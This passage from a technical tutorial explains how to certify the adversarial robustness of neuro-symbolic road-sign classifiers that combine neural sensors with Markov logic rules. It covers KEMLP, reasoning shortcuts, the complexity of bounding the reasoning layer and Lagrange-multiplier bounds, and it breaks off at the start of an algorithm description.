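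Yang and colleagues' illustration shows a similar improvement for "stop sign", from 0.3 to 0.7. It also shows the lower limit for the word "STOP" rising from 0.9 to 0.95. These two rules cannot produce that rise, because the word appears only on the left of an implication. With weights of 3, they lower the word's guaranteed probability from 0.90 to 0.74 and raise the octagon's from 0.90 to 0.97. The same rules can therefore widen the guarantee for one statement and narrow it for another.

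The guarantee also depends on which helper sensors the attacker can reach. In the following table, the stop-sign sensor's worst case is always 0.3 and both rules have weight 3.

| Worst-case octagon output | Worst-case word output | Guaranteed probability of "stop sign" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.498 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.17 |

If an attacker can push the outputs of all three sensors to 0.3, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.17, below the 0.30 guaranteed by the stop-sign sensor alone. Under the rules, the helper sensors' low outputs count as evidence against a stop sign.

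### When the helpers are strong enough

The rules raise the guaranteed probability when the octagon rule's factor is larger than the word rule's divisor. These can be written as

- octagon factor: 1 − (1 − k)(1 − p_oct)
- word divisor: 1 − (1 − k)·p_word

where p_oct and p_word are the worst-case outputs. The factor is larger exactly when (1 − k)(1 − p_oct) is smaller than (1 − k)·p_word. Cancelling 1 − k leaves 1 − p_oct < p_word, or

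p_oct + p_word > 1.

Two equally strong rules of this form therefore help exactly when the helpers' worst-case outputs sum to more than one. This condition does not depend on the stop-sign sensor or the strength of the rules. If the rules have different weights, 1 − k no longer cancels, and a stronger word rule can make up for a weaker word sensor.

The strength of a rule determines how much the guarantee changes. In this table, both helpers have the same worst-case output, and the stop-sign sensor's worst-case output is again 0.3.

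| Weight of each rule | Helpers at 0.9 | Helpers at 0.5 | Helpers at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rules) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| hard rules | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Stronger rules raise the guarantee when p_oct + p_word is above one, lower it when the sum is below one, and have no effect when it is exactly one. Most of the change occurs by the time the rule weight reaches 3. Even hard rules cannot move the odds beyond the sensor's own odds multiplied by p_oct/(1 − p_word).

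Meeting the condition does not ensure a certificate. With helpers at 0.9, the guaranteed probability exceeds one half only when the rule weight is above ln 3, about 1.1. Two equal helpers with worst cases between 0.5 and 0.7 improve the guarantee, but they cannot outweigh a stop-sign sensor at 0.3, so no rule weight can raise the guaranteed probability above one half.

The condition also makes the weights hard to choose. A designer sets them once, but the helpers' worst-case outputs vary between photographs and fall as the perturbation bound C_I grows. Strong rules can therefore raise certified accuracy when the bound is small and lower it when the bound is large.

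### When every interval crosses one half

A more general limit applies however many sensors and rules a pipeline has. Suppose the rules are hard, each class has exactly one possible world that satisfies them, and the rules give all these worlds the same weight. For road signs, each class would then have a fixed list of attributes, all of which must match.

Take the correct class c and any rival d. Sensors on which their two worlds agree contribute the same factor to both probabilities, so they cancel. Each remaining sensor multiplies the ratio P(c)/P(d) by its odds r = p/(1 − p) if its statement is true for c, and by 1/r if the statement is false for c. If every sensor interval contains 1/2, the attacker can set every output to 1/2. Every r is then 1, so the rival is as probable as the correct class. The probability of c is therefore at most one half, and the pipeline cannot certify it. If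 the intervals extend beyond 1/2 on both sides, the attacker can push each output further against c and make the rival more probable than c.

Adding sensors does not change this result, because each new sensor whose interval contains 1/2 only adds another factor that the attacker can set to 1. But the argument assumes that the attacker can reach any combination of outputs in the box, so a collective certificate could avoid the limit.

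Sensors whose intervals stay on the correct side of one half can outweigh those whose intervals cross it. Suppose the rules are two-way, so that a stop sign always has both the octagon and the word, and the only alternative has neither. With worst-case outputs of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, the odds of "stop sign" are (3/7) × 9 × 9 ≈ 34.7, a guaranteed probability of 0.97. The one-way rules of the running example reach at most 0.79. But two-way rules also lose more when the octagon and word sensors fail. With all three sensors at 0.3, the guaranteed probability drops to 0.07, against 0.16 for hard one-way rules.

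If the rules allow more worlds for one answer than for another, the first can be certified even though every interval crosses one half. If the word rule is the only rule and is hard, it allows three combinations of the two statements: neither, a stop sign without the word, and both. Two of the three contain a stop sign, so when both sensors output 1/2, the pipeline gives "stop sign" a probability of 2/3. Even with both worst-case outputs at 0.45, the guaranteed probability is 0.60. This certificate comes from a built-in bias towards "stop sign", which also makes it harder to certify that a photograph contains no stop sign.

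### KEMLP: helpers that are right often enough

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a design called KEMLP for resisting actual attacks. It combines a main network, which recognises the sign, with two kinds of helper:

- A permissive model detects something sufficient for the answer, as in "the word 'STOP' ⇒ stop sign".
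- A preventative model detects something necessary for it, as in "stop sign ⇒ octagon".

Each model outputs yes or no, and KEMLP combines the outputs in a weighted vote. A permissive model that detects its feature adds its weight to "yes". If it detects nothing, its rule holds whatever the answer is, so the model has no effect. A preventative model adds its weight to "no" when its feature is missing and otherwise has no effect. The designer fits the weights to a mixture of clean and attacked examples.

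Gürel and colleagues describe each helper model by a truth rate α and a false rate ε. For a permissive model, α is the share of stop signs on which it detects its feature, and ε is the share of other signs on which it does so. For a preventative model, α is the share of other signs on which it finds the feature missing, and ε is the share of stop signs on which it wrongly does so. These rates may differ between clean and attacked images.

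Their simplest result concerns n helpers of each kind, all with the same α and ε, where α exceeds ε. The main network is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones, and stop signs make up half of each group. The average accuracy, weighted by the shares of clean and attacked images, is then at least

1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²).

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, five helpers of each kind guarantee 97% accuracy. With α = 0.6 and ε = 0.4, five of each guarantee only 33%, and reaching 98% takes fifty of each.

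The requirement α > ε closely matches the condition for the running example. On stop signs, the word helper's truth rate is the probability that it detects the word, and the octagon helper's false rate is one minus the probability that it detects the octagon. For the truth rate to exceed the false rate, the two detection probabilities must sum to more than one. In KEMLP these probabilities are average frequencies over many images, whereas a certificate requires the worst-case outputs on a single image.

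Gürel and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for beating the main network, but it can be demanding. Suppose the main network is right on all clean images and 5% of attacked ones, the two groups are equally common, and every helper has α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The condition then requires seven helpers of each kind, although fewer may work in practice.

Both results assume that the models' errors are independent given the true sign and whether the image is clean or attacked. A perturbation designed to fool several networks at once could violate this assumption.

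Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP in 2021 on twelve types of German road sign, replacing the German stop signs with American ones for the physical attacks. Stickers and similar physical changes reduced a standard network's accuracy on attacked stop signs to 5%, and KEMLP raised it to 87.5%. With a network already trained to withstand patches on the image, KEMLP raised accuracy from 90% to 100%. The next table gives the results for attacks that change every pixel by a limited amount, measured on a scale from 0 to 255.

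| Largest change to a pixel | Standard network (2021) | KEMLP (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 48.9% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% |

The rules lowered the standard network's accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point. The clean accuracy of a network trained on strong attacks had fallen to 74.7%, and the rules raised it to 91.5%.

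These figures probably overstate the protection against an attacker who knows the whole system. In the white-box tests, where the attacker can inspect a model's internals, the attacks targeted only the main network, so the helpers faced perturbations designed to fool a different model. Gürel and colleagues also attacked an imitation of the complete pipeline, but that gives the attacker less information than the real networks would.

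More recent evidence comes from attacks that tamper with the training data. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* compared a neuro-symbolic system with ordinary networks on four tasks and found that rules protect well when the answer the attacker wants violates them, but help little otherwise.

### False and incomplete rules

If a rule is false for a particular photograph, a valid certificate can protect a wrong answer.

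Consider a billboard that displays the word "STOP". The word sensor correctly stays between 0.97 and 0.99 under every allowed perturbation, and the stop-sign sensor stays between 0.05 and 0.20. Without rules, the pipeline can certify the correct answer, "not a stop sign". With the word rule alone, the result depends on the rule's strength:

- At weight 3, the probability of "stop sign" lies between 0.40 and 0.81, so there is no certificate for either answer.
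- With a hard rule, it lies between 0.64 and 0.96, so the pipeline certifies a stop sign that does not exist.

An octagon rule of the same strength can limit the damage. If the octagon sensor cannot exceed 0.10 and both rules have weight 3, the highest possible probability of "stop sign" is 0.38, and the correct answer is certified again. If both rules are hard, the highest possible probability is 0.71, and the correct answer is not certified. A soft rule therefore offers a smaller possible gain than a hard one but does less damage in cases where the rule doesn't hold.

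Certified accuracy reveals such errors if the test set contains the exceptions. The 2020 paper by Yang and colleagues also reports a "certified ratio", which counts every stable prediction, right or wrong. A false hard rule can raise this ratio while lowering certified accuracy.

Incomplete rules cause a different problem when a developer trains the sensors through the reasoning layer, using only the final answers as feedback. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) uses the term "program pitfall" for cases where the network learns to output false facts because they lead the given program to the right answer. In one example about family relationships, the program was too limited to derive the correct answer from the true facts, and a trained system reached it by outputting the false fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son.

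Gürel and colleagues note that domain experts have to design the rules for each application. An expert can check whether stop signs are octagonal on the roads where the system will operate, but it is harder to check whether the network's "octagon" output really indicates an octagon.

### Sensors that satisfy the rules but mean something else

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case in which a system predicts accurately and obeys the rules but gives its concepts the wrong meaning. The driving model that represents pedestrians as red lights is one example. Shortcuts can occur even if the rules are complete and correct, the data contain no errors and the training set covers every combination of concepts. Accuracy on the final answers cannot reveal them, because the right and wrong concepts lead to the same answers.

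A small addition task shows how this happens. The training data are an image of 4 and 5 with the answer 9, and an image of 3 and 2 with the answer 5. A network gets both sums right if it reads every digit correctly, but also if it reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a network reads every pair of digits that sums to 10 as 8 and 2.

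Whether the rules exclude such readings is a mathematical question about the rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) considers four kinds of image, showing the digits 0 to 3, and two rules: the labels for 0 and 3 must sum to 3, and so must the labels for 1 and 2. Even when each label must be used exactly once, eight assignments satisfy both rules, and only one is intended. Fixing the label of the image that shows 1 leaves two assignments, because the labels for 0 and 3 can still be swapped. Fixing one of those as well leaves only the intended assignment.

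The alternatives come from symmetries in the rules. Any two labels that can be swapped without breaking a rule produce a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues show that checking for swaps can miss shortcuts, because rules based on clock arithmetic may allow all the labels to rotate together even when no two can be swapped. They prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. For smaller sets of rules, their algorithm finds the shortcuts and adds constraints until only the intended assignment remains.

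Labelling each concept separately removes much of the danger, and Yang and colleagues train their image sensors this way. However, the labels may still not distinguish some concepts. Among their twelve types of road sign, only the stop sign is octagonal, so "stop sign" and "octagon" have the same label on every image. The octagon network could learn to recognise the printed word or the red background instead of the shape and still make no mistakes on the data.

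The rules strengthen the guarantee only if some sensors resist an attack that defeats others. If the octagon network in effect duplicates the stop-sign network, an attack that pushes one to 0.3 may push the other there too, in which case the guaranteed probability in the running example falls from 0.73 to just under one half. Measuring the sensor intervals would reveal this weakness for the perturbations they cover, but not what the octagon network has learned to recognise or how it would respond to a blue octagon.

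A narrow interval can even come from a useless sensor. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes networks that give a rule an unintended meaning from networks that satisfy it trivially. An octagon sensor that outputs 1 for every photograph never breaks "stop sign ⇒ octagon". No perturbation can change its output, so its interval is as narrow as possible, but the rule no longer has an effect. In the running example, replacing a good octagon sensor with this one would raise the guaranteed probability of "stop sign" from 0.73 to 0.75 but remove the protection for speed-limit signs.

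A certificate for the final answer remains valid despite a shortcut, because the proof concerns the sensors' numerical outputs and holds whatever those outputs mean. But a shortcut changes what a proof about the concepts establishes. Marconato and colleagues give the example of verifying that a vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. If the pedestrian sensor responds to something other than pedestrians, the proof shows only that the vehicle stops for whatever the sensor responds to. If a developer reuses the sensors under new rules, the existing certificate does not cover the resulting answers.

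Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train networks to satisfy the rules while also comparing each input with a handful of examples that have concept labels, which made the learned concepts considerably more accurate on two synthetic tasks and a driving dataset. Test images for a road-sign pipeline would need to separate features that normally occur together, for example by showing an octagon without the word "STOP" and the word without an octagon.

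## How hard it is to check the reasoning layer

Once each sensor's output is bounded by an interval, certifying the pipeline requires finding the lowest and highest final probability that any combination of outputs within those intervals can produce. Computing that probability for one combination may require summing over exponentially many possible worlds, and there are infinitely many combinations. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work grows with their size, shows how hard the task is in general and which sets of rules make it easier.

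### Finding, counting and choosing

There are 2ⁿ ways to assign true or false to the n statements in a logical formula. Finding an assignment that satisfies the formula may take a long time, but checking a proposed one is quick. Deciding whether one exists is therefore a problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

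The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many assignments satisfy a formula. In the running example, four of the eight possible assignments satisfy the two hard rules. Knowing the count is enough to tell whether any satisfying assignment exists, but finding one gives little information about how many others there are.

PP is a class of yes-or-no problems about counting. Its standard example is MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula. A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses MAJSAT to show that deciding whether adversarial examples make up less than a given share of the region around an input is PP-complete. Robustness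 questions can therefore involve counting even without a reasoning layer.

NP^PP combines searching with counting. A "yes" still has a short proof, but checking the proof may require answers to PP questions. The standard example splits the statements into two groups and asks whether some setting of one group lets at least half the settings of the other satisfy the formula. In the running example, suppose we can choose the value of "octagon". Setting it to false leaves only one of the four combinations of "stop sign" and "STOP" consistent with the rules, but setting it to true leaves three, so the answer is yes.

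Computing a reasoning layer's output can be as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. For any formula, we can add a new statement v and a hard rule that v is true exactly when the formula is. If every sensor outputs 1/2 and v has no sensor of its own, all consistent worlds have the same weight, so the probability of v equals the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. A fast method for computing the output of every pipeline would therefore solve every problem in #P quickly.

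### Turning a robustness checker into a counter

Yang and colleagues proved that checking robustness is, in general, no easier than computing the output, even though a checker needs to report only whether the output can change by more than some amount. They showed how to recover the output from a series of yes-or-no answers about its stability.

Let Z1 be the total weight of the worlds in which the query is true, Z0 the total weight of the others, and R = Z0/Z1. The output is 1/(1 + R), so it is enough to find R. The method multiplies the weight of every world in which the query is true by e^β, which tilts the distribution towards the query when β is positive and away from it when β is negative. The output becomes

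e^β·Z1 / (Z0 + e^β·Z1) = 1 / (1 + R·e^(−β)).

As β increases, this quantity follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The curve is steepest where it crosses one half, at e^β = R, so anyone who can find the steepest point can compute R.

A robustness checker can locate this point. The method treats β as the only parameter open to perturbation and lets it move by up to a small amount x. For a fixed β, it asks the checker whether the output always changes by less than a threshold δ, then narrows δ by binary search. This gives Y(β), the largest possible change. An outer binary search then adjusts β until Y(β) is close enough to its maximum. The maximum is always

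(e^(x/2) − 1) / (e^(x/2) + 1),

whatever the rules are, so the searcher knows in advance which value to look for.

The following table applies the method to the worst case of the running example, where the stop-sign sensor outputs 0.3, both helpers output 0.9 and both rules have weight 3. With a perturbation x of 0.1, the maximum of Y is about 0.025.

| β | Output after tilting | Largest change Y(β) |
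|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.047 | 0.0047 |
| −2 | 0.266 | 0.0200 |
| −0.985 | 0.500 | 0.0250 |
| 0 | 0.728 | 0.0202 |
| 2 | 0.952 | 0.0048 |

The output is most sensitive near β = −0.985, so R is about e^(−0.985) = 0.373. The untilted output is then 1/1.373 = 0.728, which agrees with the 0.73 from the direct calculation.

Strictly, Y has two equally high peaks, at ln R − x/2 and ln R + x/2, with a very shallow dip between them. Yang and colleagues prove that the search still ends at a β within x of ln R, so choosing x = ln(1 + ε) gives the output to within a relative error of about ε.

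As stated, the theorem covers only approximate counting and allows a number of queries proportional to 1/ε². An exact count needs an exponentially small ε, which would make this allowance exponentially large. But the binary searches use far fewer queries than the theorem allows, because each further digit of precision adds only a modest number. The searcher can therefore make ε small enough to round the estimate to an exact count. This supports Yang and colleagues' broader conclusion that checking robustness is #P-hard for general MLNs. In their 2020 version, they apply the same reduction to Bayesian networks, which represent dependence between statements with arrows and conditional probabilities.

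In a pipeline, β represents extra log-odds from a sensor for the query. The reduction therefore needs only one uncertain sensor, and the outputs of all the others can be known exactly. The hardness comes from the sum over possible worlds, so narrowing the other sensors' intervals does not remove it. The hardness result concerns the worst case over all sets of rules. The running example has only eight worlds and is easy to check.

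### Why the worst case lies at a corner

If computing one output is feasible, the remaining task is to search the box of sensor intervals. The form of the output makes this search finite.

Pick one sensor i and hold the others fixed. Its odds p_i/(1 − p_i) multiply the weight of each world in which its statement is true. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of the output by 1 − p_i gives

output = [(1 − p_i)·A + p_i·B] / [(1 − p_i)·C + p_i·D].

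Here A is the total weight of the worlds where the query is true and statement i is false, and B is the total weight of the worlds where both are true. C and D are the corresponding totals when the query can be either true or false. All four leave out sensor i's own factor, so none depends on p_i.

The numerator and denominator are both linear in p_i, and the slope of their ratio has the same sign as BC − AD. This expression does not contain p_i, so as p_i increases, the output either always rises, always falls or stays constant. An attacker can therefore move p_i to one end of its interval without getting a worse result. Doing this for each sensor in turn leads to a corner of the box, so the lowest and highest outputs both occur at corners.

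This argument does not require the optimisation problem to be convex, which Yang and colleagues note that it need not be. But the direction in which each sensor should move may depend on the others. Consider a pedestrian signal that works properly exactly when one of its two lamps, red or green, is lit. With outputs p_red and p_green and no other evidence, the probability that it works is

p_red(1 − p_green) + p_green(1 − p_red).

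Raising p_red increases this probability if p_green is below one half and decreases it if p_green is above one half. Suppose both outputs can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7, and an attacker wants to lower the probability to make the signal appear broken. When both outputs are 0.7, the probability is 0.42. Changing either output alone to 0.2 raises it to 0.62, so a search that changes one output at a time stops at 0.42. The minimum is 0.32, reached when both outputs are 0.2.

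A certificate must therefore rule out every corner, and n sensors have 2ⁿ of them. The road-sign pipeline has 25 sensors, which gives 33,554,432 corners. At one millisecond per inference, checking them all would take more than nine hours for a single photograph.

Manginas and colleagues reach the corner property through circuits. A circuit for a weighted model count represents a polynomial that is linear in each sensor output, and the extremes of such a polynomial over a box lie at its corners. In their driving example, the probability of obeying the rules is

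(1 − p_car)(1 − p_red)·p_accelerate + p_brake.

This formula also shows how a corner can be unreachable. One network chooses between accelerating and braking, so p_accelerate and p_brake must sum to one. If p_brake can vary between 0.6 and 0.9, then p_accelerate varies between 0.1 and 0.4. With p_car = 0.8 and p_red = 0.6, the lowest corner combines 0.6 for braking with 0.1 for accelerating and gives 0.608. Those two outputs sum to 0.7, so the network can never produce them together. The lowest reachable value is 0.632, so the box gives a lower bound that is slightly too low.

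### Counting and choosing at once

In February 2025, Manginas and colleagues described exact bounding of the reasoning layer as NP^#P-hard, because it involves a search over corners and a #P-hard count at each one. The version published that September, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), instead states that a decision version of the core computation is NP^PP-complete. The two classes are equally powerful, since enough PP questions can determine a count digit by digit. The newer result is sharper because a complete problem must also belong to its class, which limits how hard it can be.

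The problem is to decide whether some choice of outputs within the sensor intervals makes the weighted model count reach a given threshold. It belongs to NP^PP because a "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked with a PP question. The proof lists the interval endpoints that form a corner where the count reaches the threshold, and checking it means comparing one weighted count with that threshold.

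The other direction is a reduction from the standard NP^PP problem with its two groups of statements. Each statement whose value may be chosen gets the interval from 0 to 1, and every other statement gets a fixed sensor output of 1/2. A corner then sets all the chosen statements to true or false, and the weighted count is the fraction of settings of the remaining statements that satisfy the formula. Deciding whether some corner reaches one half is the original problem, so bounding the reasoning layer is at least as hard.

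An attacker can prove that a pipeline is vulnerable within the box by naming one bad corner, which anyone can check with a single inference. A defender must show that no corner breaks the guarantee, and in general there is no comparably short proof of that. Exact verification is also hard for the sensing half, because finding the worst output of a neural network is NP-hard, as Manginas and colleagues note. But checking a candidate image takes only one pass through the network, whereas checking a candidate corner of the reasoning layer may require an exponentially large sum.

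Compiling the rules into a circuit removes this repeated sum, because the #P-hard work is done once in advance and each corner then takes a single pass. Manginas and colleagues describe the remaining work for each input as an NP problem. With 25 sensors there are still 33.5 million corners, so an exhaustive search at one microsecond per pass takes about 34 seconds per photograph, and each additional sensor doubles that time. Manginas and colleagues therefore propagate approximate bounds through the circuit instead of searching exactly.

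Other structures can also make a single inference fast. In their 2020 version, Yang and colleagues point to factor graphs with small treewidth, which roughly means that the graph resembles a tree and an algorithm can process it a few statements at a time. Inference can also be fast when rules apply in the same way to many objects. *Complexity of Weighted First-Order Model Counting in the Two-Variable Fragment* (2024) discusses "domain-liftable" languages, in which the counting time grows polynomially with the number of objects. These methods normally give every object the same weights, whereas a sensor assigns its own probability to each object, so the result doesn't carry over directly. Even with fast inference at each corner, it is still necessary to choose among the corners.

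### Interval probabilities in Bayesian networks

Researchers on imprecise probability studied nearly the same problem long before anyone certified neural pipelines. They worked with credal networks, which are Bayesian networks whose probabilities are known only to lie within sets, such as intervals. The task is to bound the probability of a query over all the values the sets allow.

An MLN pipeline can take the form of a credal network. Each sensor's statement becomes a node with an interval for its probability, and each rule becomes a node with arrows from the statements it mentions. The rule node is true with probability 1 if those statements satisfy the rule and with probability k = e^(−w) if they break it, where w is the rule's weight. Conditioning on all rule nodes being true multiplies each world's probability by the k of each rule it breaks, as the MLN does. The range of the query's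 probability in this network is therefore the range the certificate needs.

De Campos and Cozman proved in 2005 that bounding a query in a general credal network is NP^PP-complete. Manginas and colleagues found the same complexity twenty years later for circuits and neural sensors. De Campos and Cozman also proved that bounding a query is still NP-complete in polytrees (networks with no loops even when the direction of the arrows is ignored) whose nodes have few parents, although ordinary inference in these networks is fast. Restricting the network in this way removes the counting problem but leaves a search problem, as compilation does.

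An important exception is 2U, an exact algorithm that Fagiuoli and Zaffalon published in 1998 for polytrees in which every node has only two possible values. 2U passes intervals between neighbouring nodes, rather than single numbers as in ordinary inference, and each node combines its neighbours' intervals by checking their endpoints. The running time grows linearly with the number of nodes, provided that no node has many parents. The restriction to two values is essential because one interval then describes everything that can vary about a node's probability. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues later proved that the problem is NP-hard even in a tree where one node has three values and the rest have two.

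2U applies to the running example because its rules form a chain without loops. The octagon rule links "octagon" to "stop sign", and the word rule links "stop sign" to "STOP". 2U does not apply to the road-sign pipeline, because some of its rules exclude pairs of attributes of the same type. Three shapes that exclude one another are enough to form a loop.

### The tree-structured case

Yang and colleagues' 2020 version contains its own method for a tree-structured case. Each statement in the tree depends on two others below it, down to the sensors at the bottom. Let y₁ and y₂ be the probabilities of the two lower statements, and let P(1|a,b) be the probability that the upper statement is true when the lower ones have the values a and b. The probability of the upper statement is then

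F = P(1|0,0)(1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) + P(1|0,1)(1 − y₁)y₂ + P(1|1,0)y₁(1 − y₂) + P(1|1,1)y₁y₂.

This function is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of y₁ and y₂ when the other is fixed. Its maximum and minimum are therefore at corners of the rectangle that y₁ and y₂ can occupy. The largest and smallest of the four corner values give the interval for the upper statement, and the calculation continues up the tree.

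The result is exact for the box because the two branches share no sensors, so an attacker can push one branch to either end of its interval without restricting the other. A tree with 25 sensors has 24 upper statements and needs 96 evaluations of F, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check 33.5 million corners. The tree is also a polytree with two-valued nodes, so 2U applies to it.

However, the procedure printed in the 2020 version misclassifies a saddle point as a minimum or a maximum. It finds the point inside the rectangle where both slopes of F are zero, then classifies it by the sign of the coefficient of y₁y₂. The second derivative of F with respect to either variable alone is zero and the mixed derivative is nonzero, so F rises from this point in some directions and falls in others.

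In the pedestrian signal example, both slopes are zero when p_red and p_green equal 0.5, where the probability that the signal works is also 0.5. If both outputs can vary between 0.3 and 0.7, the printed procedure takes 0.5 as the maximum, but setting one output to 0.7 and the other to 0.3 gives 0.58. The procedure can therefore produce an upper limit that an attacker can exceed, which would invalidate the certificate. The printed formula also assumes that P(1|0,1) equals P(1|1,0), so that the two lower statements have interchangeable effects. Evaluating the full expression for F at all four corners corrects both problems and makes the bound tight, as Yang and colleagues intended.

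### Rules that fix the direction of every sensor

Some networks with loops are also easy to check, because the rules determine in advance which corner is the worst. Suppose every rule has a positive weight and is an implication between two statements, neither of them negated. An inequality that Fortuin, Kasteleyn and Ginibre proved in 1971 then implies that no two statements are negatively correlated, so raising any sensor's output can never lower the probability of any statement. The output is lowest at the corner where every sensor is at its lower end, and highest at the opposite corner. Checking therefore takes two inferences instead of 2ⁿ, however many implications there are. The running example is one of these networks.

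Exclusions preserve this property if the statements can be divided into two groups, with implications only within a group and exclusions only between groups. The rules "nothing is both a great ape and a siamang" and "siamang ⇒ lesser ape" meet this condition, with "great ape" in one group and "siamang" and "lesser ape" in the other. An attacker who wants the answer "siamang" should lower the great-ape sensor's output and raise the outputs of the siamang and lesser-ape sensors as far as possible.

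Three mutually exclusive statements cannot meet the condition, because two of them must share a group. Whether raising one sensor's output makes a statement more or less probable can then depend on the other sensors' outputs. Suppose A and B each strictly exclude C, while a weak rule makes worlds with both A and B only 10% less probable. Raising the output for B counts slightly against A, but it also counts against C, which conflicts more strongly with A. The probability of A therefore rises if the sensor for C outputs more than 0.1, and falls otherwise. The road-sign pipeline has many exclusions of this kind among its attributes, so its designer cannot rely on this shortcut.

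### Sensitivity analysis: a bound from one inference

When none of these structures applies, a designer can accept a looser bound from sensitivity analysis of Bayesian networks, which measures how much the answer to a query can change when the network's probabilities change. Chan and Darwiche gave a simple bound on the effect of changing one probability in 2002. In 2005, they published a distance between distributions that bounds the change in the odds of any query.

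Applied to an MLN pipeline, the idea gives a short rule. If a sensor's odds change by a factor of e^d, the weight of every world either stays the same or changes by that factor. The total weight for the query and the total weight against it therefore each change by a factor between 1 and e^d. Their ratio, which is the output's odds, can change by at most e^|d| in either direction. With several sensors, the log-odds of the output change by at most

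|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d_n|,

where d_i is the largest change in the log-odds of sensor i. The bound holds for any rules of any strength, and it requires only one inference, at the unperturbed image.

Suppose that on the original photograph the stop-sign sensor outputs 0.90 and both helpers output 0.95, and that an attack can lower the stop-sign sensor to 0.3 and each helper to 0.9. With both rules at weight 3, the output starts at log-odds of 4.48, a probability of 0.99. The stop-sign sensor can lose 3.04 in log-odds and each helper 0.75, a total of 4.54. The guaranteed log-odds are therefore −0.06, a probability of 0.485. This is just below the 0.5 needed for a certificate, although the true worst-case probability is 0.73.

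The bound is loose here because it counts each helper's full change toward the output, even though the soft rules pass on only part of that change. The total loss grows with the number of sensors. If 25 sensors each lose 0.2 in log-odds, the total is 5, enough to reduce an output of 0.99 to about 0.40.

A designer can recover some of the lost precision by combining this bound with the corner search. If only 10 of the 25 sensors have wide intervals, checking their 1,024 corners with the other sensors at their original outputs gives the lowest log-odds for that group. Subtracting the possible changes of the other 15 sensors then gives a valid lower bound for the whole box. This helps only when the rules permit exact inference at each corner.

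## Bounding a Markov logic network with Lagrange multipliers

When a pipeline has too many sensors to check every corner, and its rules have none of the structures that make the check easy, a designer needs a bound that takes fewer inferences. Yang and colleagues derive one for MLNs. They assume an inference oracle, a procedure that returns the sums Z1 and Z2 for any sensor outputs, and use it to bound Z1/Z2 over the whole box of sensor intervals. The query can be any yes-or-no question about a possible world, such as whether the statement "stop sign" is true in it.

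### Separating the numerator from the denominator

Z1 and Z2 depend on the same sensor outputs. Lowering the stop-sign sensor's output shrinks both sums, and the effect on their ratio depends on which shrinks faster. Bounding each sum separately, as if an attacker could choose different outputs for each, would be much simpler, but the resulting bound could be far too pessimistic. Yang and colleagues allow separate choices but add a penalty for differences between them.

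Measure each sensor's change as a shift in its log-odds. Let u_i be the shift of sensor i in the numerator and v_i its shift in the denominator. The true problem requires u_i = v_i for every sensor, so adding the term λ_i(u_i − v_i) changes nothing, whatever number λ_i is. Now drop the requirement. The attacker has more options than before, so the minimum can only fall, and what remains is a valid lower bound:

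ln(output) ≥ min over u of [ln Z1(u) + Σ λ_i·u_i] − max over v of [ln Z2(v) + Σ λ_i·v_i].

This is one half of Lemma 4.1 in Yang and colleagues. The other half gives an upper bound by exchanging the minimum and the maximum. The λ_i are Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to replace a constraint with a penalty.

An attacker who wants a small ratio would choose low outputs in the numerator and high outputs in the denominator, so that u_i is less than v_i. A negative λ_i penalizes this choice, but if λ_i is too negative, the attacker does better by making u_i greater than v_i. The bound holds for every choice of multipliers, so any certificate it gives is valid, although a bad choice can make the bound too loose to give one.

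### Monotonicity and convexity

For fixed multipliers, the bound still requires finding a minimum and a maximum over the whole box. Yang and colleagues prove two facts that help with this.

Take either of the bracketed expressions and raise the log-odds of sensor i slightly. The expression changes at the rate

q_i + λ_i,

where q_i is the probability that statement i is true among the worlds in that sum. For Z2 these are all the worlds, and for Z1 only those in which the query is true. Since q_i lies between 0 and 1, the expression can never fall as the sensor's output rises if λ_i is at least 0, and can never rise if λ_i is at most −1. In both cases the extremes are at known ends of the interval, and no search over outputs is necessary.

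The second derivative is q_i(1 − q_i), which is the variance of a variable that is true with probability q_i. A variance is never negative, so the expression is convex. When λ_i lies between −1 and 0, the maximum is still at an end of the interval, but the minimum may be in the interior, where q_i = −λ_i. With many sensors, the minimum is routine to compute, but the maximum is at one of the 2ⁿ corners, and nothing indicates which one. Yang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using only multipliers that are at least 0 or at most −1, which they say already gave reasonable results in their experiments.

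### The search over multipliers

Their Algorithm 1 is a loop around the lemma. For a lower bound, it works as follows:

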